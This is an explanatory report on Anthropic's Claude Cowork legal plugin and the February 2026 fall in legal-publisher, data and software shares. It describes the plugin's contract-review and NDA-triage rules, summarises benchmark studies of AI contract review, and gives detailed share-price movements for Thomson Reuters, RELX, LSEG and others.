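# Anthropic's legal plugin and the February 2026 fall in legal, data and software shares

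## What happened, and which companies were involved?

On Friday 30 January 2026 Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, released eleven free plugins (add-ons for particular kinds of job) for Claude Cowork, its software for office work. One was for lawyers who work inside companies. On Tuesday 3 February, shares in companies that sell legal information, business data and office software fell sharply in Europe and then in North America. *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026) reported one-day losses of more than 15% at both Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, and LegalZoom, an online legal service. RELX, which owns the rival database LexisNexis, fell by at least 10%. Press reports the same day named the legal plugin as the trigger.

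### Anthropic, Claude and Claude Cowork

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, which is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to write and analyse text on request. The company's backers include Google and Amazon, and Allwork.Space's *Anthropic Pushes AI Deeper Into White-Collar Work With 10 New Enterprise Plug-Ins* (2026) described a public share offering as widely expected.

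Most people know such models as chatbots. The user types a question, the model answers, and the user does the rest of the job, such as finding the right file, pasting the answer into it and saving a new version. An agent does more of that work. The user gives it a goal, and it works out the steps and carries them out, using files and other software.

Claude Cowork is an agent of this kind, and it grew out of Claude Code, which Anthropic had built for programmers. They soon began using Claude Code for other work too. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the launch post of 12 January, this prompted the company to build a version for everyone else. The user picks a folder on their own computer, and Claude can then read, edit and create files in it. Anthropic gave modest examples, such as sorting and renaming downloads, turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, and drafting a report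 from scattered notes. Claude cannot open folders that the user has not shared, and it asks before taking significant actions. Anthropic also warned that Claude can delete files if told to, and may misread an instruction.

The programmer Simon Willison tried Claude Cowork on its first day. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026), he argued that Claude Code had always been a general agent, able to do almost anything a person can do by running code on a computer, but had lacked a suitable interface. On that view, Cowork made an existing ability available to people who do not program. Goodman points out in a Law Gazette article, *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, that the launch of Cowork did not rattle the markets, which made their reaction to the plugins three weeks later a surprise.

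A plugin adapts Claude to one kind of job. Anthropic's release post, *Customize Cowork with plugins*, lists four possible components. Skills are written instructions for a piece of work. Connectors let Claude read from or act in another program, such as a company's document store, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced. Slash commands are typed shortcuts that start a set procedure. Sub-agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude Cowork plugins to help users automate more tasks* (2026), are versions of Claude set up for one task, with their own instructions and data-access permissions.

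In Anthropic's own example, a plugin for a sales team could link Claude to the customer database, describe the firm's sales process, and add commands for researching a prospect or following up on a call. The plugin consists of files that the team can open and change. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* reports that teams can make these changes in plain language, without writing code.

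The legal plugin was one of eleven in a set for general office work. The others covered sales, marketing, finance, customer support, product management, data analysis, biology research, personal productivity, searching a company's documents, and creating new plugins. Anthropic charged nothing for the plugins and published them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but only customers with a paid Claude subscription could run them in Cowork.

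### What in-house lawyers do

Many companies employ their own lawyers to handle contracts, personal data and disputes, and hire outside law firms for work that is too large or specialised, such as a takeover or a major lawsuit. According to *Legal*, Anthropic's product page for the plugin, the company built it for several groups within these in-house legal teams. Commercial counsel negotiate contracts with customers and suppliers. Product counsel advise on whether a new product is lawful. Privacy and compliance lawyers deal with data protection and other regulation, and litigation support staff gather and preserve documents for court cases.

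Much of the work of in-house lawyers is repetitive. Before two companies discuss a possible deal, each usually wants the other to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a short contract to keep information secret. NDAs are much alike, and the lawyer checks a handful of points, such as how long the duty of secrecy lasts and which country's law applies. The lawyer compares these with the company's playbook, which sets out what the company wants in a contract, what it will accept, and what must go to a senior lawyer. Most sales contracts go through a similar but longer check. Standard letters are also checked this way, such as a reply to a person who asks what data the company holds about them, or a notice telling staff to keep documents for a lawsuit. The legal plugin covers this routine work, with commands for reviewing contracts, sorting incoming NDAs and drafting standard replies.

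In-house legal teams already buy software for these jobs, and how they pay for it helps explain why a free plugin worried the sellers. Mark Allen, who directs legal operations at the property company Zillow, told Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) that many large companies already subscribe to Claude or a competing model for all their staff. A legal department that builds on that subscription spends nothing from its own technology budget. Allen said some specialist legal tools amount to "glorified prompts" at a high price. Sheena Ferrari, who used to run legal operations at Snap and other technology companies, was less sure of the saving because she would have to hire someone to set up the plugin.

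### What the companies sell

The companies whose shares fell have less in common than the headlines suggested. The table gives the main business of eight of them.

| Company | What it sells | Main customers |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Westlaw legal research, Practical Law guidance, tax and accounting software, Reuters news | Law firms, courts, governments, corporate legal and tax departments, accountants, news media |
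| RELX | LexisNexis legal research, scientific and medical publishing, data for judging fraud and insurance risk, trade exhibitions | Lawyers, researchers, doctors, insurers, governments |
| Wolters Kluwer | Reference works and software for medicine, tax, compliance and law | Hospitals, accountants, compliance departments, lawyers |
| London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) | Financial data and news, and the stock exchange itself | Banks, fund managers, traders |
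| Experian | Credit reports and other data about people and businesses | Lenders, other businesses, consumers |
| Pearson | Textbooks, courses and examinations | Schools, universities, students, employers |
| Sage | Accounting and payroll software | Small and medium-sized businesses |
| LegalZoom | Online legal documents and company registration | Small businesses, consumers |

Of these companies, only Thomson Reuters, RELX (which owns LexisNexis) and Wolters Kluwer are legal publishers. They compete directly, and Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names LexisNexis and Wolters Kluwer as the main global rivals of its legal business. Experian does not review contracts, and Pearson does not sell to legal departments. Stonor (2026), in *RELX, Wolters Kluwer Shares Plunge on AI Competition Fears*, put both, along with LSEG, in a looser group of shares vulnerable to competition from AI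 start-ups. LegalZoom sells legal help, but largely to people without in-house lawyers. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026) treated LegalZoom's fall as a sign that investors were selling a whole sector without much regard to what each company does.

Even the legal publishers get only part of their revenue from law. RELX's *Key financial data* shows legal revenue of £1,806 million in 2025, about 19% of the £9,590 million total; the risk division, which sells data and analysis to insurers and others, brought in nearly twice as much. Wolters Kluwer's *2025 Full-Year Report* (2026) shows that the legal and regulatory division brought in €1,005 million of €6,125 million, about 16%. Thomson Reuters relies more on its legal business. Marchese (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow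 Business*, put the legal segment at roughly half of $1.46 billion in quarterly revenue, though that total appears to cover only the company's three largest segments, excluding news and print.

What these companies sell also falls into three kinds, and the plugin bears on each of them differently.

Court judgments in the United States are public, so a legal publisher earns its money from what its editors add to them. Thomson Reuters employs 1,500 lawyers as editors. They write headnotes, which summarize a judgment's points of law, and sort those points under the West Key Number System, a classification of American law. The company says it makes 1.6 million such additions a year to a collection of 1.9 billion documents.

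Data here means records that customers search or use in calculations, such as Experian's credit histories, LSEG's market prices, and the American public records that investigators search through Thomson Reuters' CLEAR service. These companies also sell to one another. LSEG distributes Reuters news to banks and other financial firms, which makes it Thomson Reuters' largest customer, at about 5% of Thomson Reuters' revenue.

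Workflow software is the program in which a customer does a job from start to finish. Examples include Sage's accounting packages, ONESOURCE, which companies use to calculate and report their taxes, and much of CoCounsel, the Thomson Reuters AI assistant that reviews documents and drafts letters. The legal plugin does similar work to CoCounsel. It reviews contracts against the customer's own playbook and does not include a law library. Marchese therefore saw a greater threat to Thomson Reuters' workflow software, a major focus of the company's growth plans, than to its legal database.

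The publishers sell their databases and software together. Thomson Reuters, for example, combines its AI assistant with Westlaw and Practical Law in one product, CoCounsel Legal. It also reports revenue by type of customer, so its segment figures do not show how much revenue depends on the database and how much on the software around it. Investors on 3 February could therefore only guess what share of the business the plugin could affect.

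### Why a share can fall before a sale is lost

A share is a claim on part of a company's profits for as long as the company lasts, so its price depends mostly on profits that nobody has earned yet. RELX's *Fast Facts* (2026) lists the company's market value, the share price multiplied by the number of shares, as about £37 billion on 19 February, after the fall. Its adjusted operating profit for 2025, before interest and tax, was £3.3 billion. Buyers were paying for roughly eleven years of that profit, so a change in what they expected of the 2030s could move the price a good deal even if this year's sales stayed the same.

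Sales could hardly have changed in two trading days, because Thomson Reuters gets 81% of its revenue from subscriptions and other recurring sources, and Wolters Kluwer 83%. On 5 February Thomson Reuters reported that revenue had grown 7% in 2025, excluding currency movements and the buying and selling of businesses, and forecast growth of 7.5% to 8% for 2026. A week later RELX forecast another year of strong growth in its *2025 Results* (2026).

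Investors were worried about future growth, and good results for 2025 could not settle that question because they covered a period before the plugin existed. In a Reuters report that LexisNexis carried on its website, analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley described most of the investors they had spoken to as "overwhelmingly bearish" on Thomson Reuters. These investors doubted that its legal business could keep growing at the same pace against specialised AI tools. Michael Kennedy, who heads legal technology research at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, similarly told Goodman that the sell-off was "more a bet against future growth than against survival".

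### Timeline, 12 January to 24 February 2026

Evans (2026), in *AI software sell-off*, reported further selling of RELX and LSEG on the Wednesday. On the Thursday, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases New Model That's Adept at Financial Research* (2026) linked the model to another part of the same market, the analysis of company accounts and filings.

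| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 12 January | Anthropic launches Claude Cowork for subscribers who pay $100 or $200 a month. |
| Friday 16 January | Anthropic opens Cowork to subscribers on its $20 plan. |
| Friday 23 January | Anthropic opens Cowork to business customers on its Team and Enterprise plans. |
| Friday 30 January | Anthropic releases eleven plugins for Cowork, including the legal plugin. |
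| Monday 2 February | The trade site Artificial Lawyer covers the legal plugin. |
| Tuesday 3 February | Legal, data and software shares fall sharply, led by RELX and Wolters Kluwer. |
| Wednesday 4 February | RELX and LSEG meet more selling in London; several other shares regain part of their losses. |
| Thursday 5 February | Thomson Reuters reports its 2025 results; Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6. |
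| Tuesday 10 February | Anthropic releases Cowork for Windows. |
| Thursday 12 February | RELX reports its 2025 results; Anthropic raises $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. |
| Tuesday 24 February | Anthropic announces partnerships with software, data and legal companies, and several partners' shares rise. |

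## What does the legal plugin do, and how well?

The legal plugin is a small folder of text files. It adds no new AI model and almost no program code. Claude does the reading and drafting. Anthropic wrote the files to describe in plain English how an in-house legal team would want that work done.

### What the folder holds

The legal plugin's folder has separate files for commands, skills and connectors, the same layout that TestingCatalog's *Anthropic adds plugins support for Claude Cowork on paid plans* (2026) described for all eleven plugins. The legal plugin comes with five commands.

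| Command | What Claude does |
|---|---|
| /review-contract | Compares a contract with the company's playbook, flags the differences and suggests new wording |
| /triage-nda | Sorts an incoming NDA into one of three groups, according to how much legal attention it needs |
| /vendor-check | Finds the company's existing agreements with a supplier, with their expiry dates and main terms |
| /brief | Writes a morning summary, a note on a legal question, or a quick briefing on an incident |
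| /respond | Fills in one of the company's standard replies |

Six skills contain the method behind the commands. They cover contract review, NDA triage, privacy compliance, standard replies, rating legal risks and preparing for meetings. Claude opens a skill when the job matches its description, so a lawyer can also ask for help in plain words, without using a command. Each skill file is a few pages long. Anthropic's *Contract Review Skill*, at 10.6 kilobytes, begins by giving Claude a role ("You are a contract review assistant for an in-house legal team"), then provides checklists, rules and examples.

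Anthropic's read-me file, *Legal Productivity Plugin*, lists connectors to Slack for messages, Box and Egnyte for stored documents, Atlassian for tracking projects, and Microsoft 365 for email, calendars and documents. The /vendor-check and /brief commands depend heavily on these connectors because a company's agreements and deadlines are usually spread across several systems. If a connector is missing, Claude should say so and suggest that someone check by hand.

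Damien Behan, innovation and technology director at the law firm Brodies, told Goodman that the plugin is "effectively a set of prompts", meaning written instructions to a model. Anyone can use them with any large language model, and Behan said law firms already used similar ones in other legal AI tools. Anthropic's *NDA Triage Skill* (2026) lists the files' licence as Apache 2.0, which allows others to copy and change them. Behan did see the combination with Cowork as different, because it lets Claude take account of a firm's own documents. Michael Kennedy of Addleshaw Goddard agreed that none of it was technically new, since a lawyer could already have built the same thing in Claude Code.

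### How Claude reviews a contract

The lawyer types /review-contract and supplies the contract as a file, a web link or pasted text. Claude then asks which side the company is on, when the deal must close, and what concerns the lawyer most. In Anthropic's example, the lawyer answers that the company is the customer, wants to finish by the end of the quarter, and cares most about data protection and liability.

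Next, Claude looks for the playbook in a folder that the legal team has shared with Cowork. The team writes the playbook as a text file with an entry for each main type of clause. If there is no playbook, Claude offers to help write one. It can also go ahead using common commercial standards, but it must label the review as based on them. The lawyer could use such a review to see whether a clause is unusual, but not whether the company objects to it.

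Before flagging anything, Claude should identify the type of contract and read all of it, because one clause can change the effect of another. For instance, a company's promise to cover all of the other side's losses from a certain kind of claim is less alarming if a later clause limits the total either side can owe.

Claude then goes through the important clauses one at a time. The skill has checklists for six subjects: limits on liability, promises to cover the other side's losses (indemnities), intellectual property, data protection, the contract's length and termination, and governing law. On data protection, for example, Claude checks how quickly the supplier must report a data breach and whether the supplier can pass personal data to subcontractors without telling the customer.

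Each clause gets one of three flags:

- GREEN means that the clause matches the company's standard position, improves on it, or differs in a way that hardly matters. Claude notes it and suggests no change.
- YELLOW means that the clause falls short of the standard position but is within a range the company could negotiate. Claude drafts new wording and a fallback in case the other side refuses.
- RED means that the clause is outside the acceptable range, is on the playbook's list for a senior lawyer, or creates a serious risk. Claude explains the risk, estimates what the company could lose, offers more usual wording, and recommends who should decide.

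For each redline, or marked-up change to a contract, Claude quotes the current text, gives the replacement, and adds a one- or two-sentence reason that the lawyer could send to the other side. It also ranks the change as a must-have, a should-have or a nice-to-have. Anthropic advises raising the must-haves first and giving up some of the nice-to-haves in exchange for the should-haves, and warns that overly aggressive changes slow a negotiation.

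### An example: the liability cap

Suppose a company is buying software for $120,000 a year. The contract will probably contain a liability cap, which limits how much one side can recover from the other if something goes wrong. In Anthropic's sample playbook, the standard position is a cap of 12 months' fees for both sides, and the acceptable range is 6 to 24 months. For this contract, the standard cap is $120,000 and the acceptable range is $60,000 to $240,000.

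| Cap the supplier offers | Months of fees | Flag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | 18 | GREEN | Claude notes that the term is better than standard |
| $120,000 | 12 | GREEN | Claude notes that the term is standard |
| $60,000 | 6 | YELLOW | Claude drafts a request for $120,000, with a fallback |
| $30,000 | 3 | RED | Claude recommends sending the clause to a senior lawyer |
| No cap | None | RED | Claude recommends sending the clause to a senior lawyer |

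Anthropic uses 18 months, 6 months and uncapped liability as examples in the skill file. The $30,000 offer is RED because it is half the lowest figure in the acceptable range. The skill also lists a cap of three months' fees among the common problems with these clauses. If a software fault cost the customer $200,000, the customer could recover at most $30,000, compared with $120,000 under the standard position. Claude would explain this, propose a cap of 12 months' fees, and refer the decision to someone more senior.

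The liability cap in the sample playbook protects both sides, so removing it altogether would expose the customer as well as the supplier. If a contract removed the cap only for the supplier, two of Anthropic's rules would conflict. The clause would be GREEN because it is better for the customer than the standard position, but RED because uncapped liability is on the playbook's list of matters for a senior lawyer. A cap of $300,000 causes the same problem because it is good for the customer but above the acceptable range. A legal team can avoid these conflicts by writing separate positions for buying and selling.

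Claude works out these ranges and assigns the flags by reading the text each time, and nothing in the folder does this mechanically. So the result depends on how clearly the team wrote its playbook and how reliably Claude follows it.

### Sorting NDAs and sending standard replies

For NDAs, Anthropic supplies much more of the standard itself. Its *NDA Triage Skill* contains a ten-point checklist, including what counts as confidential, how long the duty of secrecy lasts, and what happens to the documents afterwards. It also lists five exceptions that every NDA should contain, including exceptions for information that is already public and information that the recipient developed independently.

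An NDA is GREEN only if it meets ten conditions. For example, the agreement must last one to three years, and the duty of secrecy must continue for two to five years after that. It must not ban hiring the other side's staff or competing with it. A five-year agreement, or one missing an exception that the lawyer could easily add, is YELLOW. An NDA is RED if it contains a ban on competing, a fixed penalty or a hidden transfer of intellectual property, or if it is really a commercial contract. Anthropic suggests that a GREEN NDA can go for signature the same day, a YELLOW one should take one or two business days, and a RED one three to five.

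Anthropic states at the top of the skill that qualified legal professionals should review all of Claude's analysis before anyone relies on it, but the rule for a GREEN NDA is "No counsel review required." The time saving depends on that rule, because a lawyer who rechecked every GREEN NDA would save little. The rule also makes passing a bad NDA as GREEN the worst mistake Claude can make here, since no lawyer may see the NDA before someone signs it.

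The rules are also inconsistent about residuals clauses, which appear in some NDAs and let people use what they remember of the other side's information. The rules list a narrow residuals clause both among the terms a GREEN NDA may contain and among the terms that make an NDA YELLOW. Claude has to choose between the two ratings, and that choice determines whether a lawyer reads the NDA.

Standard replies have stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Canned Responses Skill* covers seven kinds of letter: personal data inquiries, notices to keep documents for a lawsuit, privacy questions, suppliers' questions, NDA requests, subpoenas (court orders to hand over evidence) and insurance notices. The legal team writes a template with blanks for names, dates and reference numbers. Claude fills these in and adjusts the deadlines and legal references to suit the jurisdiction.

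Before drafting, Claude checks for signs that a standard reply would be unsuitable. Some apply to every letter, such as a question from a regulator, possible criminal liability or media interest. Others apply to only one kind of letter. For example, a request for personal data needs individual attention if it comes from a child or from an employee in a dispute with the company. Subpoenas always go to a lawyer. If Claude finds such a sign, it should stop, explain the problem and suggest who should handle the matter. It can then offer a draft marked for a lawyer's review only.

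### What the plugin lacks

The plugin has no law library, and none of the connectors in the read-me's setup list makes up for that. A lawyer can ask /brief for a note on a legal question, but Claude must rely on its training and the company's own files. The plugin is therefore a poor substitute for Westlaw or LexisNexis, though the accuracy of legal research on those services raises separate problems.

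The sample playbook reflects American law and practice, with Delaware, New York and California as the reference points. Anthropic tells teams in Europe, Britain, Australia and elsewhere to rewrite it before relying on the results. It also says that licensed attorneys should review all outputs, but the software doesn't enforce this.

The plugin was also unfinished at launch. Anthropic released plugin support as a research preview, an early version that was still changing. Plugins were saved only on each user's machine, so a legal department could not yet manage one shared copy. Cowork still ran only on Apple computers.

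Kozaris, Campbell and Kumaragamage, of the Australian law firm Allens, tried the plugin that month and judged it well executed for an early version in *AI and the legal profession*. They thought legal teams without technical staff would struggle to get much from it in the short term. They also thought specialist tools had deeper legal features and worked better inside Word and Outlook, where lawyers spend their day. They based these views on their impressions from using the plugin and did not score it. Artificial Lawyer took a similar view in an article reproduced in Practice Source's *Nothing Gives Me Greater Pleasure Than Seeing Westlaw & LN Shares Tumble*. It described the plugins' work as "mostly vanilla contract review" and said a legal team would need help from technical colleagues and an enterprise licence to use them safely.

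The safety concern is mostly confidentiality. Legal files contain trade secrets, personal data and advice that a company may be entitled to withhold from a court, and some of the information belongs to other companies. Behan warned of "shadow AI", the use by staff of tools that their employer does not centrally manage or log. If a lawyer reviews contracts this way, the company may later be unable to tell which documents the lawyer gave to Claude or which decisions relied on its output. Kozaris and colleagues also found the specialist tools stronger on data governance, meaning control over who can see and use data. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Cowork gets plugins that turn Claude into a specialized assistant* warned that Cowork still had fundamental cybersecurity issues.

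Anthropic has since dealt with part of this. According to its help page *Use plugins in Claude*, a business can now distribute plugins centrally and make some compulsory. On the Enterprise plan, it can also restrict which plugins staff install and scan them for malicious content. However, Cowork's connectors reach outside services through Anthropic's cloud, so a legal team still has to decide which documents it is willing to send through it. In May 2026 Anthropic added a much larger set of legal tools, and wrote in *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) that legal professionals had become the most engaged Cowork users of any office function.

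### How accurate is AI at reviewing contracts?

Several groups have tested AI on contract work since 2025. None of the tests below used Anthropic's plugin, but some used Claude, and one gave it a playbook and a skill file much like the plugin's.

The best comparison with lawyers is also one of the oldest, a February 2025 study in Vals AI's *Industry Reports*. It covered four legal AI products, including CoCounsel and the assistant from Harvey, a legal AI start-up. Law firms contributed more than 500 sample questions with reference answers. A staffing company then hired independent lawyers to do the same work from the same instructions, without telling them they were part of a study. An AI model marked the products' and lawyers' answers against a list of points.

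Lawyers were clearly better at redlining, scoring 79.7% against 65.0% for Harvey and 53.6% for Vincent AI, a product of the legal database company vLex. On finding and copying out information from documents, Harvey scored 75.1% and the lawyers 71.1%, a difference within the study's margins of error. The products did well when the answer was in one labelled clause, but were less thorough when it was in several places. When asked for all the text disclaiming warranties in a contract with three such clauses, every product found at least one, but none found all three. The companies could withdraw their products before publication, and LexisNexis did, so the published results may make the industry's products look better than they were. The products tested are also now almost two years old.

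AI has done better at writing contracts than at checking them. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reported a test of 13 AI tools on 30 drafting tasks. Lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, the best lawyer 70%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.3%, which is one more draft than the best lawyer. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small model trained on Japanese law that met 83% of the requirements when it wrote a contract from a list of agreed terms. When it reviewed clauses from the other side, it raised only 24% of the points in the official commentary. The two scores measure different things, but they suggest that doing well at drafting is weak evidence of doing well at review.

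One reason is that a reviewer has to notice what is wrong or missing, and models often do not. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, planted ten kinds of flaws in real contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. Leading models often missed the subtle flaws, and had even more trouble explaining why a flaw mattered legally. *ContractScrub* tested models on the last check before signing, when a lawyer looks for wrong cross-references, misused definitions and inconsistent wording. According to *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training large models, nine lawyers with at least eight years in practice prepared its 44 contracts, recording the errors already there and adding more. Only one leading model found more than 60% of the errors, averaged across the different types.

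*The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026), by LegalOn, which sells contract review software, reported similar weaknesses in general-purpose models. LegalOn compared its own product with these models in 3,282 paired reviews, and an AI judge chose the better review without knowing which system had written it. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest general-purpose model. LegalOn found that the general-purpose models tended to confirm that a clause existed without checking the number in it. They also accepted a clause that met only one of two required conditions, and failed to notice missing terms.

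All three mistakes would matter in the legal plugin, which has to compare the liability cap with a range and check that a GREEN NDA meets all ten conditions and contains five exceptions. But LegalOn has an interest in the outcome, and its method favoured its own software, which checked each requirement separately while the general models had to check them all in one pass. Anthropic's instruction to go clause by clause might prevent some of these errors, but LegalOn did not test that. The test also did not include lawyers, and a judge's preference for one review does not show how often the other was wrong.

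*Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) gives a rough measure of how often AI models misread NDAs. It tested ten openly available models on ContractNLI, a collection of NDAs, where the task is to decide whether the text supports a given statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. The best model was right 81.2% of the time. If a model with that accuracy checked ten separate conditions, and its mistakes were unrelated, it would miss the fault in an NDA that had only one about one time in five, and wrongly flag seven of every eight faultless NDAs. These were compressed models with no special training for the task, and Claude may well do better. But even with 98% accuracy on each condition, it would send almost one in five faultless NDAs to a lawyer unnecessarily.

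The test closest to the plugin's work is RedlineBench, which the data company micro1 built with Crosby, a legal AI firm. Lawyers negotiated three imaginary software deals over four rounds and recorded which changes mattered most in each. AI models then took the place of one side. Each model received the contract as a Word file, a playbook for its side, a description of the deal, and a skill file with tools for editing. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether the model's changes met the lawyers' criteria.

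OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met 50.5% of the criteria, and Claude Fable 5 met 47.3%. The models did worst in the opening round, scoring between 18% and 30%, although the lawyers agreed most about what was important in that round. Nobody had yet marked up the contract, and the models had to decide for themselves what to raise. In later rounds, they could respond to the other side's changes and mostly scored between 50% and 60%.

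The models also gave in too easily. They accepted at least 80% of the other side's changes that the lawyers thought acceptable, but refused at most half, and sometimes as few as 6%, of those the lawyers thought they should refuse. This is a serious fault for a company that uses AI to protect its negotiating position, and giving the models a playbook did not fix it. Their edits were also clumsy. They tended to replace whole passages where a lawyer would change a few words, so their average edits ran from 318 to 518 characters, compared with 101 for a lawyer.

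The test includes no score for a second lawyer marked against the first one's criteria, and negotiators often disagree, so a score of 50% does not mean that the models were half as good as a lawyer. In the Vals AI study, practising lawyers lost a fifth of the marks for redlining. Both companies behind RedlineBench work in markets that benefit if general models look inadequate. Anthropic has also released newer models since. The weakness in the opening round is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in all four models and on the points where the lawyers agreed.

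Some evidence suggests that lawyers working with AI do better than either alone. In Harvey's *Contract Intelligence Benchmark*, the company's own test of extracting information from contracts, lawyers who used Harvey's software outscored both unaided lawyers and the AI alone by 5% or more. Harvey found that lawyers and models tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. Anthropic's plugin gives a lawyer the chance to catch Claude's mistakes when it refers a YELLOW or RED document for review, but a GREEN NDA can go to signature after review by Claude alone.

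## Which shares fell, and by how much?

LegalZoom fell the most of the eight companies described earlier, closing down 19.7% on Tuesday 3 February. Thomson Reuters lost 15.8%, RELX 14.4%, and LSEG and Wolters Kluwer about 13% each. Many press reports give other figures for the same day, mostly because reporters took the price at different hours. The table lists the largest fall reported during trading and the fall at the close separately.

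| Company | Largest fall reported before the close | Fall at the close | Closing price, 2 February | Closing price, 3 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | – | 19.7% | – | – |
| Thomson Reuters | nearly 18% | 15.8% | $109.03 | about $91.80 |
| RELX | 13.4% | 14.4% | £25.85 | £22.14 |
| Wolters Kluwer | over 10% | 13% | about €80 | about €70 |
| LSEG | 8.2% | 12.8% | £82.34 | £71.80 |
| Pearson | 4.5% | 7.7% | £9.70 | £8.95 |
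| Experian | 8.6% | 6.8% | £27.40 | £25.55 |
| Sage | 5.1% | 6.5% | about £9.66 | about £9.03 |

In London, the falls grew larger through the afternoon. LSEG was down 5.1% in a midday list from the broker Hargreaves Lansdown, 8.2% in a later one from ShareCompare, and 12.8% at the close in MoneyAM's *Late market roundup*. Pearson's fall grew from about 4% to nearly 8% over the same hours. Reports that LSEG was down 7% or 8% and Pearson 4% were therefore correct when they were written.

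Experian, by contrast, recovered a little before the close. The text of MoneyAM's article gives its fall as 8.3%, but the prices in the same article show a loss of £1.85 on a previous close of £27.40, which is 6.8%. Turner's *New Anthropic Legal Tool Rattling Data & Software Firms* reported a 10% fall in Sage, which cannot be the closing figure either. That would have put Sage among the day's five biggest fallers in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London exchange, and it was not one of them. Sage fell roughly another 6% on the Wednesday.

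Thomson Reuters, which trades in Toronto and New York, was down nearly 11% before New York opened. Marchese put the loss at more than 17% shortly before noon, and Reuters' *Claude Cowork AI Agent Deepens Software Sector Selloff* (2026) put it at nearly 18%. The shares then recovered some of the loss and closed down 15.83% in Toronto, according to the exchange's own record, TSX's *Daily Report* (2026). The same percentage fall from the previous New York close of $109.03, given in RTTNews' *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide 18%*, would give a price of about $91.80.

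Even the smaller figure was Thomson Reuters' largest one-day fall as a listed company. RELX was heading for its biggest one-day drop since 1988.

RELX's fall of £3.71 a share took about £6.7 billion off its market value, based on the total of 1,815 million shares in its notice to the London exchange, *Transactions in own shares* (2026). Kiran, in *AI apocalypse trade has a buggy logic*, put the same loss at $9 billion and the remaining value at $55 billion. Thomson Reuters, which had 445 million shares according to Stockwatch's *Globe says Thomson Reuters's Hasker remains bullish* (2026), lost about $7.7 billion (10.5 billion Canadian dollars) in market value.

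### Data, consulting and advertising

The selling on 3 February reached well beyond companies with legal customers. FactSet and Morningstar, which sell data and research to investors, closed down 10.5% and 9%. MSCI, which compiles stock market indices, lost about 7%. TMX Group, which owns the Toronto Stock Exchange and, like LSEG, sells market data, fell 8.6%. Informa, a British company that runs trade exhibitions and publishes academic journals, and Autotrader, a website for buying and selling cars, were both down 5.2% in the afternoon.

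Shares in consultancies fell because much of what these firms sell is the time of skilled office staff. The Daily Upside listed Accenture among the American companies whose shares fell. CGI, a Canadian firm that advises on and runs computer systems, lost 8.2%.

Advertising groups did worse than most software companies. Omnicom closed down 11.2% in New York, Publicis 8.9% in Paris and WPP 8.7% in London. *AI concerns pummel European software stocks* (Indyk and Masoni) cites a Barclays survey, published the day before, in which investors ranked these three as the top "AI losers" in European media.

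A list of the day's biggest fallers is a poor guide to which companies investors thought Anthropic threatened, because some of them also had news of their own. Publicis published its annual results that morning, so the plugin may not explain all of its fall. PayPal dropped 19%, about as much as LegalZoom, after missing its profit forecasts and replacing its chief executive.

### Software companies and the "SaaSpocalypse"

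Enterprise software shares also fell on Tuesday, by amounts that varied between indexes. The S&P 500 software and services index, which covers the largest American companies in the industry, fell nearly 4%. An iShares fund that holds North American software shares fell 4.6%. A group of software shares that Goldman Sachs tracks fell 6%, its worst day since April 2025, and an index of cloud software companies fell 6.4%. The S&P index fell less partly because Microsoft, whose size gives it a very large weight in that index, lost only 2.9%. Smaller firms tended to fall further. In Toronto, Shopify lost 9.7%, and Descartes and Kinaxis, which sell software for managing deliveries and supply chains, lost 9% and 8%.

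The fall got its nickname from Jefferies, an American investment bank. Jeffrey Favuzza, who works on its share-trading desk, told Bloomberg for *'Get Me Out'*, "We call it the 'SaaSpocalypse'". SaaS is short for software as a service, which customers rent by subscription and use over the internet. Favuzza described clients who wanted to sell at any price and could not name a level at which they would buy again.

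The article appeared on 3 February, before American markets opened, and covered months of selling in software shares as well as that morning's falls. Favuzza's "we call it" suggests that the desk was using the word before the legal publishers fell. Journalists soon applied it to the whole episode, including the falls in companies such as Experian and Pearson, which are not mainly software businesses. A rival name, "software-mageddon", was less popular.

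### The rest of the week

On Wednesday the selling moved to Asia and Australia. Xero, an accounting-software company listed in Sydney, fell as much as 16%. The index of Indian technology-services companies fell about 6%, its worst day since March 2020, and Infosys fell 7.1%. Firms such as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services employ large staffs to write, test and maintain software for foreign clients, and investors feared that AI agents would do more of that work. Over the week, the index fell 6.4% and its companies lost about 1.51 trillion rupees in market value (Sethuraman, 2026).

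After Tuesday the legal and data companies in London went one way and American software went another, as the table shows.

| | Tuesday 3 February | Wednesday 4 February | Thursday 5 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELX | −14.4% | −1.3% | +2.9% |
| LSEG | −12.8% | −0.1% | +5.8% |
| Thomson Reuters | −15.8% | nearly +2% | −5.6% |
| S&P 500 software and services index | nearly −4% | −0.7% | −4.6% |
| S&P 500 | −0.8% | −0.5% | −1.2% |
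| Nasdaq Composite | −1.4% | −1.5% | −1.6% |

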